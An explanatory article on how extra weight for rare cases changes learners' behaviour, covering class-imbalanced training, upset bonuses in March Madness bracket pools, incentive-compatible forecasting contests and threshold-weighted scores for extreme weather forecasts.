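# Scoring bonuses for rare cases: how extra weight on unusual inputs, outcomes and answers changes what a learner does

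## What a bonus for rare cases changes

A rare-case bonus is any rule that gives an unusual case more weight in a score, a loss or a reward than its frequency alone would. Organisers of prediction contests use one when they award extra points for predicting an upset, a win by the side that most people expected to lose. Engineers use one when they multiply the penalty for missing a rare disease, or when they build a driving test entirely from strange situations. People who use these bonuses are worried that a learner can do very well on average while failing most of the unusual cases it meets.

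*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes an extreme case. C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees (classifiers made of a branching series of questions), often prunes its tree to a single node when every class but one is rare. That node puts every example in the common class. If 99% of the data belongs to that class, the tree is right 99% of the time, but it is useless to anyone who needs to find the rare cases because it misses all of them.

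### How an average steers a learner

A learner here is anything that changes its behaviour in response to a score, such as a neural network, a weather model under revision or a person entering a forecasting contest. A score measures how well the learner did. Training tries to lower the loss, which measures how badly it did. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the usual formal goal, which is to find the predictor with the lowest expected loss on the cases it will meet in use. Nobody knows the exact distribution of those cases, so in practice training minimises the plain average loss over the available examples. With n examples, each has a weight of 1/n.

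A neural network lowers its loss by gradient descent. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares this to a ball on a hillside in the dark. The ball's position represents the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers), and the height of the ground represents the loss. The ball reaches a low point by repeatedly rolling a little and stopping. The gradient is the slope under the ball. Because the loss is an average over examples, the gradient is too. Each example contributes a small push with its own size and direction, and the network moves along the sum of these pushes.

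If 100 out of 10,000 examples are rare, and each example pushes the learner to improve about equally strongly, the rare ones supply 1% of the total pressure. "Attention" here means a share of that pressure, not the attention layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A weight multiplies a case's contribution. If each rare example has a weight of w and the others keep a weight of 1, the rare group's share becomes 100w / (9,900 + 100w), which is about 9% at a weight of 10 and half at a weight of 99.

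The rare cases' 1% share of the total gradient is only a starting figure, because the gradients from different examples don't stay equal in size. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained small networks to tell cars from trucks. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, an example's gradient shrank towards zero as the network became confident about it, while deliberately mislabelled pictures kept contributing to the gradient. If the average common case's gradient shrinks to a tenth of the average rare case's, the rare share rises to about 9%, the same share that a weight of 10 would produce if the gradients were equal.

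Without a bonus, a learner can take much longer to learn rare cases than common ones. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy problem in which each class has one parameter to learn and the class's frequency scales its gradient. At a step size of 1, the parameter for a class with 99% of the data moves 99% of the way to its best value in a single step. The parameter for a class with 1% of the data needs 459 steps to get as close. Raising the step size doesn't solve this, because the common class soon becomes unstable.

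How much this matters depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. The widely used Adam rescales each parameter's update, which removes much of the effect of frequency. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The model learned the frequent people well with every optimiser they tried. It learned the infrequent ones poorly with plain gradient descent with momentum, better with Adam, and better still with the newer Muon. Kunstner and colleagues found that extra weight on rare classes could also help plain gradient descent, but they call it an incomplete solution because such a bonus changes the training target, whereas a change of optimiser speeds up learning on rare cases without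 doing so.

Reinforcement learning replaces the loss with a reward. The learner follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the goal as finding the policy that collects the most reward over the long run. For a language model solving checkable problems, that means the highest expected reward over a set of problems. The gradient is again an average, but over answers the model generates. In the basic form that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives, each answer is weighted by its reward. An answer's effect on training therefore also depends on how often the problem appears and how often the model gives that answer. If the model gives a particular correct answer one time in a hundred, 92% of batches of eight attempts at the problem will not contain it, so it will add nothing to the gradient in those batches.

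### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases, of which 100 are rare. Model A gets 99% of the common cases and 40% of the rare ones right. Model B gets 97% of the common cases and 90% of the rare ones right.

| | Common right (of 9,900) | Rare right (of 100) | Plain average | Rare weight 4 | Rare weight 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9,801 | 40 | 98.41% | 96.71% | 69.5% |
| Model B | 9,603 | 90 | 96.93% | 96.73% | 93.5% |

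A easily beats B on the plain average. Moving from A to B loses 198 common cases and gains 50 rare ones, so B takes the lead once each rare case counts more than 198/50 = 3.96 times as much as a common one. At that point, rare cases still make up less than 4% of the total weight.

The break-even weight depends on the test set as much as on the models. If the percentages stay the same but 1,000 of the 10,000 cases are rare, B scores higher with no bonus. If only 10 are rare, B needs a weight of about 40 to break even.

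A designer who sets the weight above 3.96 judges that one rare error matters more than almost four common ones. The table can't show whether that is true. Rarity alone is a poor reason for the extra weight, because the plain average already counts rare cases as often as they occur. There has to be another reason, such as that errors on these cases do more harm, or that the test set contains fewer of them than the learner will meet in use.

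Leaving the weight at 1 also implies a judgement about how much each error matters. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) points out that plain accuracy treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, which in criminal sentencing would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. In its survey of papers from three 2024 conferences, accuracy was the most common metric at two, ICML and FAccT, where more than half of the relevant papers used it. Few of those researchers had probably decided deliberately that all errors were equal. The German credit data that Elkan discusses explicitly assign a cost of 5 to approving a loan that goes bad and 1 to refusing a good customer. A bank that accepts those figures should refuse an applicant once the chance of default passes one in six, even if the applicant will probably repay.

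### Four things people call rare

An input can be rare, such as a flatbed trailer on a road full of family cars. An observer can tell that it is unusual before anyone knows the right answer.

An outcome can be rare even when the input looks ordinary. For example, a routine match between two familiar teams can end in an upset, and nobody could have known beforehand that this match would earn the bonus. Kimura and Hino describe a matching distinction in statistics between covariate shift and target shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes between training and use, but the relationship between input and outcome stays the same. Under target shift, the mix of outcomes changes, but the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same.

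A learner's own answer can be rare. For example, a language model may reach a correct proof by an unusual route once in a hundred tries. This kind of rarity depends on the model's current state, so further training can make the answer common or eliminate it even if the data doesn't change.

Hard cases are those on which the learner often errs. They overlap with rare inputs, since lack of practice causes errors, but an input can easily be rare without being hard, or hard without being rare. The date 29 February turns up about once in 1,461 days, yet a program that knows the calendar rule handles it perfectly. An ordinary car that is far off and half hidden behind a lorry is hard to recognise, even though it is a common sight on the road.

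Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, compared labelling rare examples with labelling hard ones at the self-driving company Waymo. Regular-sized vehicles made up 96% of their vehicle examples, so they used vehicles longer than seven metres to represent rare ones. A detector trained with all the labels reached an average precision (a 0-to-1 measure of detection quality) of 0.900 on regular vehicles and 0.602 on large ones. They then took a detector trained with a tenth of the labels and added the same small amount of extra labelling, chosen in different ways. Choosing objects that the detector got wrong or gave uncertain predictions for produced 0.341 on large vehicles, slightly below the 0.355 from choosing at random. Choosing by estimated rarity produced 0.483. Their explanation is that the hard objects were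 mostly distant or hidden, with sensor data too ambiguous for more labels to help.

Even so, some papers mix rarity with difficulty, risk or usefulness for training. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), also at Waymo, built a benchmark from driving scenes that make up less than 0.03% of the miles driven. That figure measures frequency, but the "rarity score" they use to compare the benchmark with other datasets comes from a language model that they asked to consider complexity and risk as well. *nuReasoning* (2026) presents a "long-tail" driving benchmark whose clips first had to pass a threshold for difficulty. *GradTail* (2022) goes furthest and redefines "rare" examples as those that most help the model predict correctly, whichever class they come from.

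Separating rarity from difficulty takes deliberate work. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) assigned frequencies to categories of pictures at random, so a category's difficulty could not be the reason it was rare. Without a control like that, a designer who gives a bonus for rarity may be rewarding difficulty.

### Where the bonus acts, and whether it moves

A designer can use a bonus to rank finished systems or to train them. In ranking, the systems' answers are already fixed, so the weight can only reorder the list, and a weight of 4 is certain to put model B ahead of model A. The effect of using the same weight to train model A isn't guaranteed, because the weight acts through thousands of small updates and the result depends on what the model can learn from them.

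Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, show that weighting can greatly change a classifier's measured error without reliably improving the classifier when used in training. For online comments that several people had judged toxic or not, they weighted each error by the margin of the vote, so a mistake on a 10–0 comment counts about seven times as much as one on a 6–4 comment. One classifier's error rate of 5.3% became a weighted error of 1.8%, because most of its mistakes fell on comments that had divided the judges. But when they brought the weights into training, by weighting the loss, resampling, keeping only the highly weighted examples or predicting the vote margin itself, the gains were mixed or absent. Their weights reward getting clear-cut cases right, so this is evidence about weighting in general and only indirectly about rare cases.

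Some bonuses apply to both training and testing. Xu and colleagues' benchmark has 2,037 driving segments for training and 1,505 for testing. All of them are unusual, so ordinary driving effectively has zero weight in both.

The other choice is whether the weight stays fixed during training. *Class-Specific Branch Attention for Mitigating Gradient Interference under Class Imbalance* (2026) contrasts cost-sensitive learning, which penalizes errors on minority classes more heavily, with focal loss, which adjusts each example's contribution to the loss according to its difficulty. The heavier penalty typically stays the same throughout training, whereas focal loss changes the weights as the learner improves.

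An adaptive bonus can also work on whole groups. *A time-series classification framework for individual-level absenteeism prediction under severe class imbalance* (2026) analyses a loss for predicting which employees will be absent, when most are present. The loss depends on the product of the accuracy on present employees and the accuracy on absent ones. As a result, the total pull of the absent group, relative to the present group, equals the accuracy on present employees divided by the accuracy on absent ones, however few are absent. The bonus therefore shrinks as accuracy on the rare group catches up. With model A's accuracies of 99% on common cases and 40% on rare ones, the rare group would pull about two and a half times as hard as the common one. With model B's 97% and 90%, the two groups would pull almost equally.

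Weighting cases by the learner's errors can keep extra weight on a mislabelled case, because it counts as an error for as long as the learner gives the true answer. Such weights also do not necessarily favour rare cases. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) selects problems that a language model currently solves about half the time, because problems that it always or never solves give almost no gradient. A very common type of problem can therefore be selected at one stage of training and dropped at a later one.

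Every scheme of this sort raises two questions: whether the weight depends on the input, the outcome or the learner's own behaviour, and whether one learner can do well on both rare and common cases. Choosing between models A and B meant trading 198 common cases against 50 rare ones. A third model that got 99% of common cases and 90% of rare ones right would beat both at any weight, so the choice of weight between A and B would no longer matter. A bonus in training may move a learner towards that third model, or it may only trade common cases for rare ones, and this has to be checked for each method separately.

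## Upset bonuses in prediction contests

March Madness, the US men's college basketball tournament, is a knockout of 64 teams with six rounds and 63 games. Before it starts, people predict the winner of every game on a tree diagram called a bracket, which they enter in pools with colleagues or strangers. The NCAA, which runs the tournament, estimates that people fill out 60 to 100 million brackets a year, according to the Durango Herald (2026).

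The NCAA splits the field into four regions and gives each team in a region a rank, called a seed, from 1 (the strongest) to 16. In the first round seed 1 plays seed 16, seed 2 plays seed 15, and so on down to 8 against 9. Most pools award 1 point for a correct first-round pick and double the award each round, up to 32 points for the champion, as Inside Science's *NCAA Tournament Pool* (2010) explains. Robison (2025), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Chalk Brackets in March Madness*, complains that this scoring favours a bracket with no upsets, which many people regard as boring or even as a kind of cheating. Some pools therefore award extra points for a correctly predicted upset. As a rough guide to how common this is, about 20% of the brackets that one advice site recommended in 2019 were for pools with bigger rewards for upsets, according to TeamRankings' *Top Upset Picks for Seed-Based Scoring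 and Upset Bonus Pools* (2021).

### The break-even bonus

Suppose a correct pick earns 1 point, plus b more if it is an upset. The match then has a weight of 1 + b if the underdog wins and 1 if the favourite does, so the weight depends on the outcome. Let p be the underdog's chance of winning. Picking the underdog earns p(1 + b) points on average and picking the favourite earns 1 − p, so the underdog is the better pick when

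p(1 + b) > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1/(2 + b).

With no bonus, the threshold is one half, and the best pick is the likelier winner. A bonus of 1 point lowers the threshold to one third. The same rule with b = 4 gives the threshold of one sixth in Elkan's German credit example.

The bonus changes an entrant's pick only when he puts the underdog's chance of winning between 1/(2 + b) and one half. In that range he should pick the underdog even though he expects it to lose. Someone who knew every result in advance would fill out the same bracket whatever the bonus.

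Seed 5 beats seed 12 about 65% of the time. Robison considers a pool that adds the difference between the seeds, here 7 points, to the usual 1 point. Picking the favourite then earns 0.65 points on average and picking the underdog earns 0.35 × 8 = 2.8, so everyone should pick the underdog unless they are at least 89% sure of the favourite. The two picks would earn the same on average if the bonus b were 0.65/0.35 − 1, or about 0.86 points. An entrant who picks the underdog in all four of these matches each year gets 1.4 right on average, against 2.6 for one who picks the favourites.

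Other matches need very different bonuses. BracketOdds, a site at the University of Illinois, lists the first-round records for 1985 to 2026. The break-even bonus is the better seed's wins divided by the worse seed's wins, minus 1.

| Seeds | Better seed's wins and losses | Break-even bonus | Per place of seed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 v 16 | 162–2 | 80 | 5.33 |
| 2 v 15 | 153–11 | 12.9 | 0.99 |
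| 3 v 14 | 141–23 | 5.1 | 0.47 |
| 4 v 13 | 131–33 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| 5 v 12 | 106–58 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 6 v 11 | 100–64 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 7 v 10 | 101–63 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 8 v 9 | 77–87 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

A flat bonus of 0.83 makes seeds 5 and 12 equally good picks, but it favors seeds 9, 10 and 11 in their matches and leaves seeds 13 to 16 as poor picks. A bonus proportional to the seed difference could balance every match only if the last column had the same value in every row. If the pool awards one extra point per place of difference, the worse seed scores more first-round points on average in every match except 1 against 16, although the margin for seed 15 is tiny. An entrant who picked accordingly would get about 12 of the 32 first-round games right, compared with about 24 for an entrant who picked the better seeds.

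An upset bonus cannot help in games between seeds 8 and 9, because the nominal underdog has won more than half of them and the bonus just gives extra points for picking the likelier winner. Upset rates also change over time. Seed 6 had a record of 71–33 against seed 11 up to 2010 and has gone 29–31 since, which moves the break-even bonus from 1.15 to slightly below zero. An organiser who set the bonus using the first 26 tournaments would have given too many points for that upset ever since.

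Robison searched for a compromise with a computer program that treated an underdog worth more than the favourite as five times as bad as the opposite imbalance. He settled on a bonus of half the round's points. In the first round, this makes an underdog worth picking if its chance of winning is above 40%. Someone who knows only the records still does best by picking the better seed in every match except 8 against 9. But the margin is small in some matches (an expected 0.61 points for seed 6 against 0.59 for seed 11), so modest evidence for an upset is now a reason to pick it.

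### Scoring by inverse probability

Ted Gooley, a biostatistician in Seattle, created a scoring system, described by Inside Science, that awards each correct pick 1 divided by the probability of that result, estimated from the tournaments of 1985 to 2009. Better seeds won 75% of all games in those years, so at that overall rate a correct pick would earn 1.33 points for a favourite and 4 for an underdog. The system uses a separate probability for each pairing of seeds. For pairings that had rarely occurred, Gooley used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities from past cases.

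A correct pick with probability p scores 1/p points, so its expected score is p × 1/p = 1. Someone who knows only the base rates therefore expects 1 point from every pick and 63 from the whole bracket, whichever teams they choose. When seeds 5 and 12 meet, a correct pick scores 1.54 points for the 5 seed and 2.86 for the 12 seed. The ratio is 1 to 1.86, so this rule applies the break-even bonus to each match.

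Suppose an entrant has studied the two teams and gives the underdog a 40% chance where the base rate is 35%. He expects 0.40/0.35 = 1.14 points from picking the underdog and 0.60/0.65 = 0.92 from picking the favourite, so he should pick the underdog even though he thinks it will probably lose. The expected score for each pick is his own probability divided by the base rate, so he gains only by knowing something the base rate leaves out. Gooley wanted to reward that knowledge. He thought a fan who could spot an opponent likely to trouble a strong team deserved more points than one who had picked a 1 seed to beat a 16 seed.

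The drawback is that a pick no longer shows which team the entrant expects to win. An entrant who picks the 12 seed under plain scoring thinks it has more than an even chance, but under Gooley's scoring he need only think its chance is above 35%. If entrants' estimates fall above and below the base rate equally often, they will pick the 12 seed in half of these matches, although 12 seeds will win only about a third of all such matches. A blog post, *A better March Madness pool* (2006), calls such choices "insincere picks" and proposes an auction-style pool instead.

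Kaplan and Garstka (2001), in *March Madness and the Office Pool*, provide some evidence that a bonus rewards knowledge beyond the seeds. They built three models of team strength, using regular-season results, an expert's ratings and Las Vegas betting odds. They also wrote a program that finds the bracket with the highest expected score under a wide range of scoring rules. The program has to optimize the whole bracket at once, because picking a team to win in the second round requires picking it in the first. Over 188 games in four tournaments in 1998 and 1999, the models picked between 108 and 111 winners. Picking by seed alone got 106, so the extra information helped very little when every correct pick counted equally.

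They also tested the models on a pool run by Erik Packard, a mathematics professor, which multiplied the points for each correct pick by (1 + n)/2, where n was the winner's seed. Correctly picking a 12 seed earned 6.5 times as many points as correctly picking a 1 seed in the same round. In 1999, picking the seeds would have scored 239,256 points, while the three models would have scored between 274,956 and 405,421. In 1998, two of the models easily outscored picking the seeds. The third, based on betting odds, scored less than picking the seeds, with 213,285 points against an expected 514,516.

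Those are only two tournaments, and the last figure shows how far a score can be from its expected value. Still, the models' advantage over the seeds was much larger here than under plain scoring. The human entrants did less well. Although the 1998 pool was designed to reward picking weaker teams, its winner scored 218,545, while a bracket that followed the seeds would have scored 233,702.

### Scoring points and winning the pool

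Kaplan and Garstka maximised expected points, but most pools pay only the top few entrants. This matters even under Gooley's scoring, where someone who knows only the base rates expects 63 points from any bracket, because the spread around that average depends heavily on the picks. On the records in the table above, picking a 1 seed would earn 1.01 points almost every time, while picking a 16 seed would earn 82 points once in 82 tries. Gooley's system gave 170 points for correctly picking an 11 seed to win its regional final and reach the last four, more than any winner of his previous three pools had scored in total. When only first place pays, second place wins no more than last place, so an entrant who is unlikely to win with an ordinary bracket can gain from a wider spread.

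Robison points out that if a 16 seed has one chance in a million of becoming champion, an entrant who relies on it will win the pool at most once in a million tries, however large the bonus. By comparison, a randomly chosen member of a 100-person pool wins once in 100 tries.

Unpopular picks can improve an entrant's chance of winning even without a bonus. Suppose a pool has 100 entrants, and the prize goes to one of the entrants who named the champion, each with an equal chance. One team has a 30% chance of becoming champion, and 48 of the other 99 entrants pick it. Another has a 12% chance, and only five pick it. An entrant who picks the first team has a 0.30/49, or 0.6%, chance of winning the prize. Picking the second team raises that chance to 0.12/6, or 2%, but lowers the entrant's expected points.

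This kind of crowding happens in real pools. In ESPN's 2015 contest, 48% of entrants picked Kentucky as champion, according to *How Much Math Do You Need to Win Your March Madness Pool?*, a Scientific American essay by a researcher on pool strategy. In *March madness?*, Metrick (1996) compared pool picks with betting-market odds and found that entrants backed local teams too heavily.

Clair and Letscher (2007), in *Optimal Strategies for Sports Betting Pools*, found that brackets designed to win large pools often had a chance of winning that was orders of magnitude higher than that of brackets chosen for expected score. According to the Scientific American essay, the improvement is 100 to 1,000 times for big internet pools, but the strategy would probably still take thousands of years to pay off. The brackets described in the essay have cautious picks in the first two rounds, never with seed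 12 over seed 5, then one or two surprises in the last four and a strong but not heavily favoured champion. A first-round upset earns only 1 point in a pool without bonuses, so differing from other entries there gains little. An upset bonus and a prize for first place can therefore encourage upsets in different parts of the bracket.

Some contests let people submit many brackets. In *The Madness of Multiple Entries in March Madness*, Decary, Bergman and colleagues (2024) chose sets of entries to maximise the expected score of the best entry in the set, so a duplicate entry would have added nothing. Their best set of 100 had a 2.2% chance of winning a $1 million prize in a real pool.

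Most entrants do roughly the opposite of what these calculations recommend. Tom Adams writes in Significance that they back the favourites for champion too often and pick too many upsets in the early rounds. McCrea and Hirt (2008), in *Match madness*, attribute the early upset picks to probability matching. If a third of the matches between seeds 5 and 12 have ended in upsets, people pick upsets in about a third of them, but they do no better than chance at choosing which ones. With an upset rate of 35%, this habit gets 54.5% of the picks right, while always taking the favourite gets 65%. With a break-even bonus, the habit no longer loses expected points, because both picks are then worth the same.

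### When contestants report probabilities

A pick shows only whether an entrant's estimate lies above or below a threshold. An organiser can learn more by asking for the probability and paying each entrant according to a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, entrants get the highest expected score by reporting what they really believe. When only the top scorer gets a prize, however, honest reporting may not be the best strategy.

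*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes 90%. If both report honestly, the forecaster who believes 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance, but her reported probability of the unlikely outcome falls from 20% to 5%. So the same kind of prize that encourages surprising picks in a bracket pool can make forecasters understate the chance of a surprise.

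Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters*, analysed forecasters who care about both their own score and beating a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. As a result, forecasters whose beliefs are well calibrated (they match the observed frequencies) can look overconfident.

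Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, runs an annual contest for March Madness probabilities. Witkowski and colleagues quote the 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, who modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Part of his effort therefore went into predicting the other contestants, which did not improve the forecasts of the games.

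*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that such distortions can persist even in contests with many events, contrary to a common assumption, and that a strong leader may move her forecasts towards 50%. In the paper's example, one forecaster knows that each event has a 90% chance of going a particular way, while her rivals know nothing and report 50%. If she reports 90%, she beats them only when more than 70% of the events go as she predicted. If she reports 70%, that threshold falls to 60%. She gives up some expected score to protect her lead.

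The distortion in her reports is large, but she gains little from it because with 32 events she would win about 99.9% of the time by being honest. A real forecaster might not bother. Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will report roughly what they believe if each is unsure enough about the other's quality and about the outcomes.

Witkowski and colleagues looked for a contest in which honesty is always strictly the best strategy. They prove that no rule can achieve this if it picks the winner without any randomness. There are only finitely many possible winners but infinitely many probabilities to report, so some dishonest report must sometimes do just as well as the honest one. Their solution is a lottery in which, for n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each forecaster's chance of winning is

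1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared difference between the report and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. With this score, the forecaster who believes the event has a 0.8 probability now thinks she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 0.8. Reporting 0.95 lowers that chance to 49.4%.

A simpler lottery, without the subtraction, would divide each forecaster's score by the sum of all the scores, but Witkowski and colleagues show that this biases reports towards unlikely outcomes. When forecasters agree that an outcome is unlikely and it happens, their scores are all low. The sum is therefore small and each point gives a larger chance of winning, which is in effect an unintended upset bonus.

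The lottery encourages honest forecasts, but it often gives the prize to a weaker forecaster. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Given enough independent events, the best forecaster almost always wins. But honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy in this version only if forecasters treat the events as unrelated, so that learning about one wouldn't change their beliefs about another. A basketball tournament doesn't fit that condition well, because a team's surprise win in the first round is also evidence about its chances in the second.

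## Scoring forecasts of extreme events without rewarding false alarms

A flood forecaster can face the same incentive as someone in a bracket pool with an upset bonus. If her forecasts count for more on days when a flood comes, she can raise her expected score by reporting a higher probability of flooding than she believes. Because her forecast is a probability, we can calculate exactly how much the bonus will raise it. We can also design scores that emphasise floods without giving her any reason to misreport it.

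Suppose she reports a probability q of a flood tomorrow. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 for a flood and 0 otherwise. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so it is −log q after a flood and −log(1 − q) after a dry day. Both are penalties, so lower is better. If she believes the true probability is p, she expects a Brier score of

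p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

The slope of this expression in q is 2(q − p), so it is lowest at q = p. The expected logarithmic score is also lowest there, so both are proper scoring rules. Some sensible-looking scores aren't proper. For example, if the score is the absolute difference between q and the outcome, a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% gets the lowest expected score by reporting 0.

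### Weights on outcomes and weights on inputs

Now let a flood count w times as much as a dry day. The expected Brier score becomes wp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when wp(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, or

q = wp/(wp + 1 − p).

The logarithmic score gives the same formula. With p = 0.1 and w = 10, the best report is 1/1.9, or about 0.53, so a forecaster who thinks a flood is unlikely should report that it is more likely than not. The weight turns odds of 1 to 9 into 10 to 9. If each outcome had a weight of 1 divided by its base rate, as in Gooley's basketball scoring, a forecaster who knew only the base rate should report 50% for every event, however rare.

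The same thing happens when the forecast is a whole distribution, for example of tomorrow's rainfall. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if an outcome y has weight w(y) and true density g(y), the best density to report is proportional to w(y)g(y). An evaluator who looks only at days with extreme rain in effect gives every other day a weight of 0, so the best forecast for that evaluator puts all its probability on extreme rain.

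A weight that depends only on the input has no such effect. Suppose forecasts for an unusual river count v times, and the evaluator fixes v before anyone knows whether the river will flood. The expected score is then

v × [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²],

and multiplying the whole expression by a positive constant doesn't move its lowest point, so the best report is still p.

The forecaster must also be unable to influence the weight. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency with a cheap automated system, A, and a more expensive system, B. B's developers see A's forecast before they issue their own, and they say B is better in heavy rain. If the agency compares the two only in hours with at least 20 mm of rain, B's developers score best by always forecasting the average rainfall they would expect if they knew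 it would reach 20 mm. If it compares them when either system forecasts at least 20 mm, B's developers can bring an hour into the comparison by raising their forecast to 20 mm. If only A's forecast decides which hours count, B's developers can no longer game the comparison, but A's developers can avoid it by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Newspapers and courts often judge forecasters only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a worthwhile strategy, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma.

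They demonstrate it with a simulation of 10,000 cases. Each outcome is the sum of a signal with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3, both drawn from normal distributions with mean zero. The "perfect" forecaster sees the signal and reports it, which is the best anyone can do. The "unconditional" forecaster sees nothing and always reports 0. The "extremist" sees the signal and reports it plus 2.5.

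| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean absolute error, top 5% of outcomes | Mean squared error, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 0.99 | 2.04 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 6.96 | 1.16 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the top 5% of outcomes, because very high outcomes mostly occur when the noise, which nobody can predict, is high. An outcome of 2 follows a signal of only 0.67 on average, so the perfect forecast is about 1.33 too low and the extremist's is about 1.17 too high. The effect depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues made the signal strong enough relative to the noise, the perfect forecaster did best on extreme outcomes too.

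Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes a version of the problem in everyday supermarket sales. The supermarket forecasts the average number of sales for each product, and every forecast is above zero. If a manager looks only at the products that sold nothing on Tuesday, the forecasts for those products were all too high, even if the forecasting system is perfect. Tichy recommends grouping the products by forecast instead. Products with a forecast of five sales should sell five on average, and the manager can check this at every forecast level.

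People who call extreme events correctly may be worse forecasters in general. Denrell and Fang, cited by Lerch and colleagues, studied economists in a Wall Street Journal survey and found a negative correlation between accuracy on extreme outcomes and overall accuracy.

### Weighting the question instead of the answer

The usual repair starts from the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. A rainfall forecast in the form of a distribution answers many yes-or-no questions at once, such as whether at most 5 mm will fall, or at most 20 mm. The CRPS takes the Brier score for each of these questions and adds them up over all thresholds z:

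CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual outcome y was z or less and 0 otherwise.

Gneiting and Ranjan's threshold-weighted CRPS, from 2011, multiplies the Brier score for each threshold by a weight w(z) before adding the scores up. To emphasise heavy rain, an evaluator can give thresholds above 20 mm a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. The evaluator still scores the heavy-rain probabilities every day, including dry days, so the score penalises false alarms. Each Brier score is lowest on average for an honest forecast, and the evaluator sets the weights in advance, so the total is too. Because the weight depends on the threshold rather than on how much rain falls, it behaves like a weight on an input.

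Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 90% chance of no rain tomorrow and a 10% chance of 30 mm. She considers reporting the chance of 30 mm as 10%, 53% or 100%. The table shows the penalty she should expect for each report under four ways of scoring.

| Reported chance of 30 mm | Brier score | Brier score, wet days count 10 times | Brier score, wet days only | CRPS for thresholds above 20 mm |
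|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 53% | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 9.0 |

Every threshold between 20 and 30 mm separates the wet days from the dry ones in the same way here, so the last column is ten times the first. Reporting 53% instead of her honest forecast lowers her penalty by 5.9 points on a wet day and raises it by 2.7 on a dry one. She expects nine dry days for every wet one, so the exaggerated report would raise her expected penalty. If some days had 10 mm of rain, the ordinary CRPS would penalize a forecast that confused them with dry days, but the threshold-weighted score would not, because both outcomes are below 20 mm.

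An evaluator can replace every forecast and observed value below the threshold with the threshold itself, then calculate the ordinary CRPS. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) uses this method for short-range rain forecasts from radar, with the threshold set at the weakest echo that counts as rain. *Xaurora* (2026), which presents a new AI weather model, does the same for very hot days.

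A second repair is the censored likelihood score of Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk, which adapts the logarithmic score. If the outcome y falls in the region of interest, the penalty is the usual −log f(y), where f is the forecast density. If y falls outside, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the total probability the forecast gave to outcomes outside the region. The score therefore ignores how the forecast spread its probability over ordinary outcomes, but it depends on how much probability went to extreme ones. On a day without heavy rain, the penalty is 0.11 for a forecaster who gave heavy rain a 10% chance and 0.76 for one who gave it a 53% chance.

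Both scores restore the correct ranking of the simulated forecasters. For outcomes above the 95th percentile, the threshold-weighted CRPS is 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist. The censored likelihood scores are 0.164, 0.204 and 2.205.

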